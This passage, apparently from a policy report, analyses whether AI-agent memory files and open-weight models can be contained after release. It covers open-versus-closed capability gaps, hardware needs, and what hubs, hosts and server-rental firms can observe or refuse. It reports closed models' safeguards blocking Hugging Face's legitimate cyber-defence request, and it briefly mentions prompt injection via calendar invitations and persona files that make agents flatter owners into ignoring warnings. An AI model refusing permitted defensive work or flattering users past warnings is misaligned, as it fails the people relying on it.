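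Chip controls are still useful when some chips leak through, because a smuggler has to pay for every chip and each one serves only one data centre. Copying an agent's memory is free and leaves the original in place. If investigators with serial numbers and customs records can't determine how many chips are in China, a regulator has little chance of counting the surviving copies of a MEMORY.md file.

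The November rule also ended an American export control on model weights, part of a 2025 framework the government had never enforced. BIS kept its main controls on chips.

### What releasing the weights takes away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no further say over the copies. Suppose a developer releases a model in June and discovers in August that hidden text in calendar invitations can easily mislead it. What it can do depends on whether people run the model on its servers or on their own:

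| The developer wants to | Model on its own servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | It switches the model off | It removes its own download, but existing copies still work |
| See who is affected | It searches the requests it receives | It depends on people to report problems |
| Fix the fault | Every agent gets the fix at its next call | It publishes a new version, which operators may ignore |
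| Keep safeguards in place | It can add checks outside the model | Anyone with a copy can change the model or leave out the checks |

Many users choose open weights for these reasons. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes how Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, which forced every application built on them to change models or stop working. A company with its own copy of an open model does not face that deadline. FitzGerald adds that people can use a small local model for sensitive tasks so that no data leaves the device.

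Safeguards can also block legitimate work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of research by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help during a cyberattack on its own systems. The models' safeguards blocked the request, so Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic objects that attackers can use a model without guardrails just as freely.

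A developer that wants to prevent misuse of an open model therefore has to act before release. It can test the model, train it to decline certain instructions, or decide not to publish it, though Sastry and colleagues warn that a thief could still do so. The developer can't take these steps with an agent's memory, which doesn't exist at release and grows afterwards on someone else's machine. The closest thing to memory that exists at release is the template AGENTS.md that comes with a framework, and operators start editing it on the first day.

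Governments can still try to restrict a model after release. In late July 2026, within a week of Moonshot AI publishing its Kimi K3 model, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restrictions on open models. A ban could change what large companies and their cloud suppliers offer, but it wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

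### How far behind are open models?

Open models are only a few months behind commercial ones, according to the most recent figures. If they were years behind, most operators would stay with the commercial providers and follow their rules.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, compares each major open-weight model with the first closed model that reached the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports the results up to early December. Most open models trailed by two to six months at release. The leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had trailed by 130 days and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

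Two other estimates are slightly older. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months using data up to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is consistent with the others. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

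Open models can trail closed ones by more in the work agents do than benchmarks suggest. Mozilla found open models about level with closed ones in coding and following instructions, but weaker in reasoning, finding information in long texts and complex tasks with tools. On the Vals Index, which tests practical work of that kind, Kimi K3 came tenth. RedMonk counters that most users need a model that is good enough, not the best one, and thinks open models reached that level between April and July 2026.

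For an enforcer who relies on providers, the gap limits how long a rule stays effective. If only commercial providers offer an ability in December, an open model will probably have it by the following summer, and operators who dislike the providers' rules can then move their agents to that model. A short-lived rule, such as an emergency block on one planted instruction, could still work well.

#### What runs on a home computer

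These comparisons use models running in data centres. Few people could run the leading open models at home. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. A gaming graphics card typically has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 65 of the 24-gigabyte cards.

How much memory a model needs depends on all its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. If each parameter takes four bits, or half a byte, a model with 27 billion parameters needs

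27 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 gigabytes,

plus some room for the conversation. That fits on one gaming card. Alibaba has released a model of this size under a permissive licence, while its version with 2.4 trillion parameters comes with limits on commercial use.

The smaller models are noticeably weaker. On the benchmark index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the overall leader. The best one for a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below the leader. Even that score may overstate what a home computer can do, because some single-chip models, such as Inkling-Small, which requires at least 180 gigabytes of memory, need a data-centre chip. The translator could probably still have a local model sort her email and book appointments, but she would notice that it was weaker if she asked it to plan a complicated trip.

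#### How many agents use open models?

Nobody seems to have published the share of self-hosted agents that use open models. The Decoder wrote in April that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic. The best recent evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of its tokens by late 2025, and eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights.

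OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the number of agents. A few heavy users can account for a large share of the tokens, and Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that open models lead in tokens but not in requests. The figures also leave out requests sent directly to services such as ChatGPT, and they can't include arrangement D, because a model on someone's own computer sends no requests to a marketplace. An enforcer would therefore have trouble estimating how many agents it was missing.

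### Why text is harder to contain than weights

Kimi K3 is about 500 million times the size of a three-kilobyte MEMORY.md file and would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. The translator could read her agent's memory to a friend over the phone, or print it on two sheets and, after a reset, retype it in about 15 minutes.

She doesn't need an exact copy either. If she loses the file, she can write "I'm vegetarian and I hate noisy restaurants" from her own memory, and the agent will behave much as it did before. Nobody can rewrite a model's weights by hand, so someone who loses that file has to find another copy or pay for a new training run. A website that wants to stop hosting a model can recognise exact copies by their hash, but hash matching would miss a paraphrased memory, which has a new hash and the same effect.

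In one respect, though, memories are easier to contain than released models, because fewer people usually want copies. People all over the world copy a good model within hours of its release, and the release is irreversible because so many strangers then hold copies. Hardly anyone wants the translator's notes about her relatives. If she or her employer sincerely wants them gone, there may be only a handful of copies to find, most of them in known backups.

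A persona file that people share online is more like published weights. Once thousands of operators have copied a SOUL.md, its author can't recall it. If it turns out to make agents flatter their owners into ignoring warnings, the author could publish a better version, but people who enjoy the flattery would have no reason to switch. The file is also small enough to paste into a chat message, so removing it from a website would achieve less than removing a model.

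### Hubs, hosts and home computers

Because the best open models are so large, most people who use them depend on another company's machines. Mozilla calls Kimi K3 open but not runnable by most people who have a copy. This gives an enforcer some places to act:

| Company | What it can observe | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| An inference host, which runs open models and sells access through an API | The text of each request, including any memory in it | Requests, prompts or customers |
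| A server rental company | The customer's account, the machines, their running time and network traffic | Customers or very large orders |
| A model hub, a website where people download weights | Which account or address downloads which model | Listings and downloads |

The inference host can see and refuse the same things as the provider in arrangement B. However, Anthropic decides who may sell access to Claude, while any company with enough chips can offer an open model if the licence permits it. A host that demanded resets could lose customers to another host running the same model. A rule requiring resets would therefore have to bind every host in a country, and even then operators could buy access abroad.

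In arrangement C, the server rental company sees less, because an operator who loads an open model onto a rented machine sends no prompts to anyone else and can encrypt the disk. The company could still ask customers with hundreds of chips what they are running and require a signed statement about resets. These steps would fit with the checks the November rule already requires, and a false statement would give the company or a regulator grounds to act. Asking the same of a customer who rents one chip for an afternoon would be pointless.

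Hubs have a different kind of influence because they control which models they list and who can download them. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, but only a small share attract much attention, so a hub could review a few thousand popular models before listing them. It could also ask people to identify themselves before they download the most capable ones. Removing a model that turned out to be dangerous would slow its spread to new users, but people who already had it could keep it or upload it elsewhere.

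None of this would help much with memory, because a hub deals with a model before any agent has used it. Two operators can download the same file on the same day, and a year later one operator's agent may have a thousand saved notes and the other's none. A hub could offer a framework with monthly memory resets next to each model, but it couldn't make operators install it.

In arrangement D, the hub may be the only company that ever has a chance to act. If the translator downloads a 13.5-gigabyte model in October, the hub's log will contain her internet address and the name of the file. After that, she can run the model without a hub or a host.
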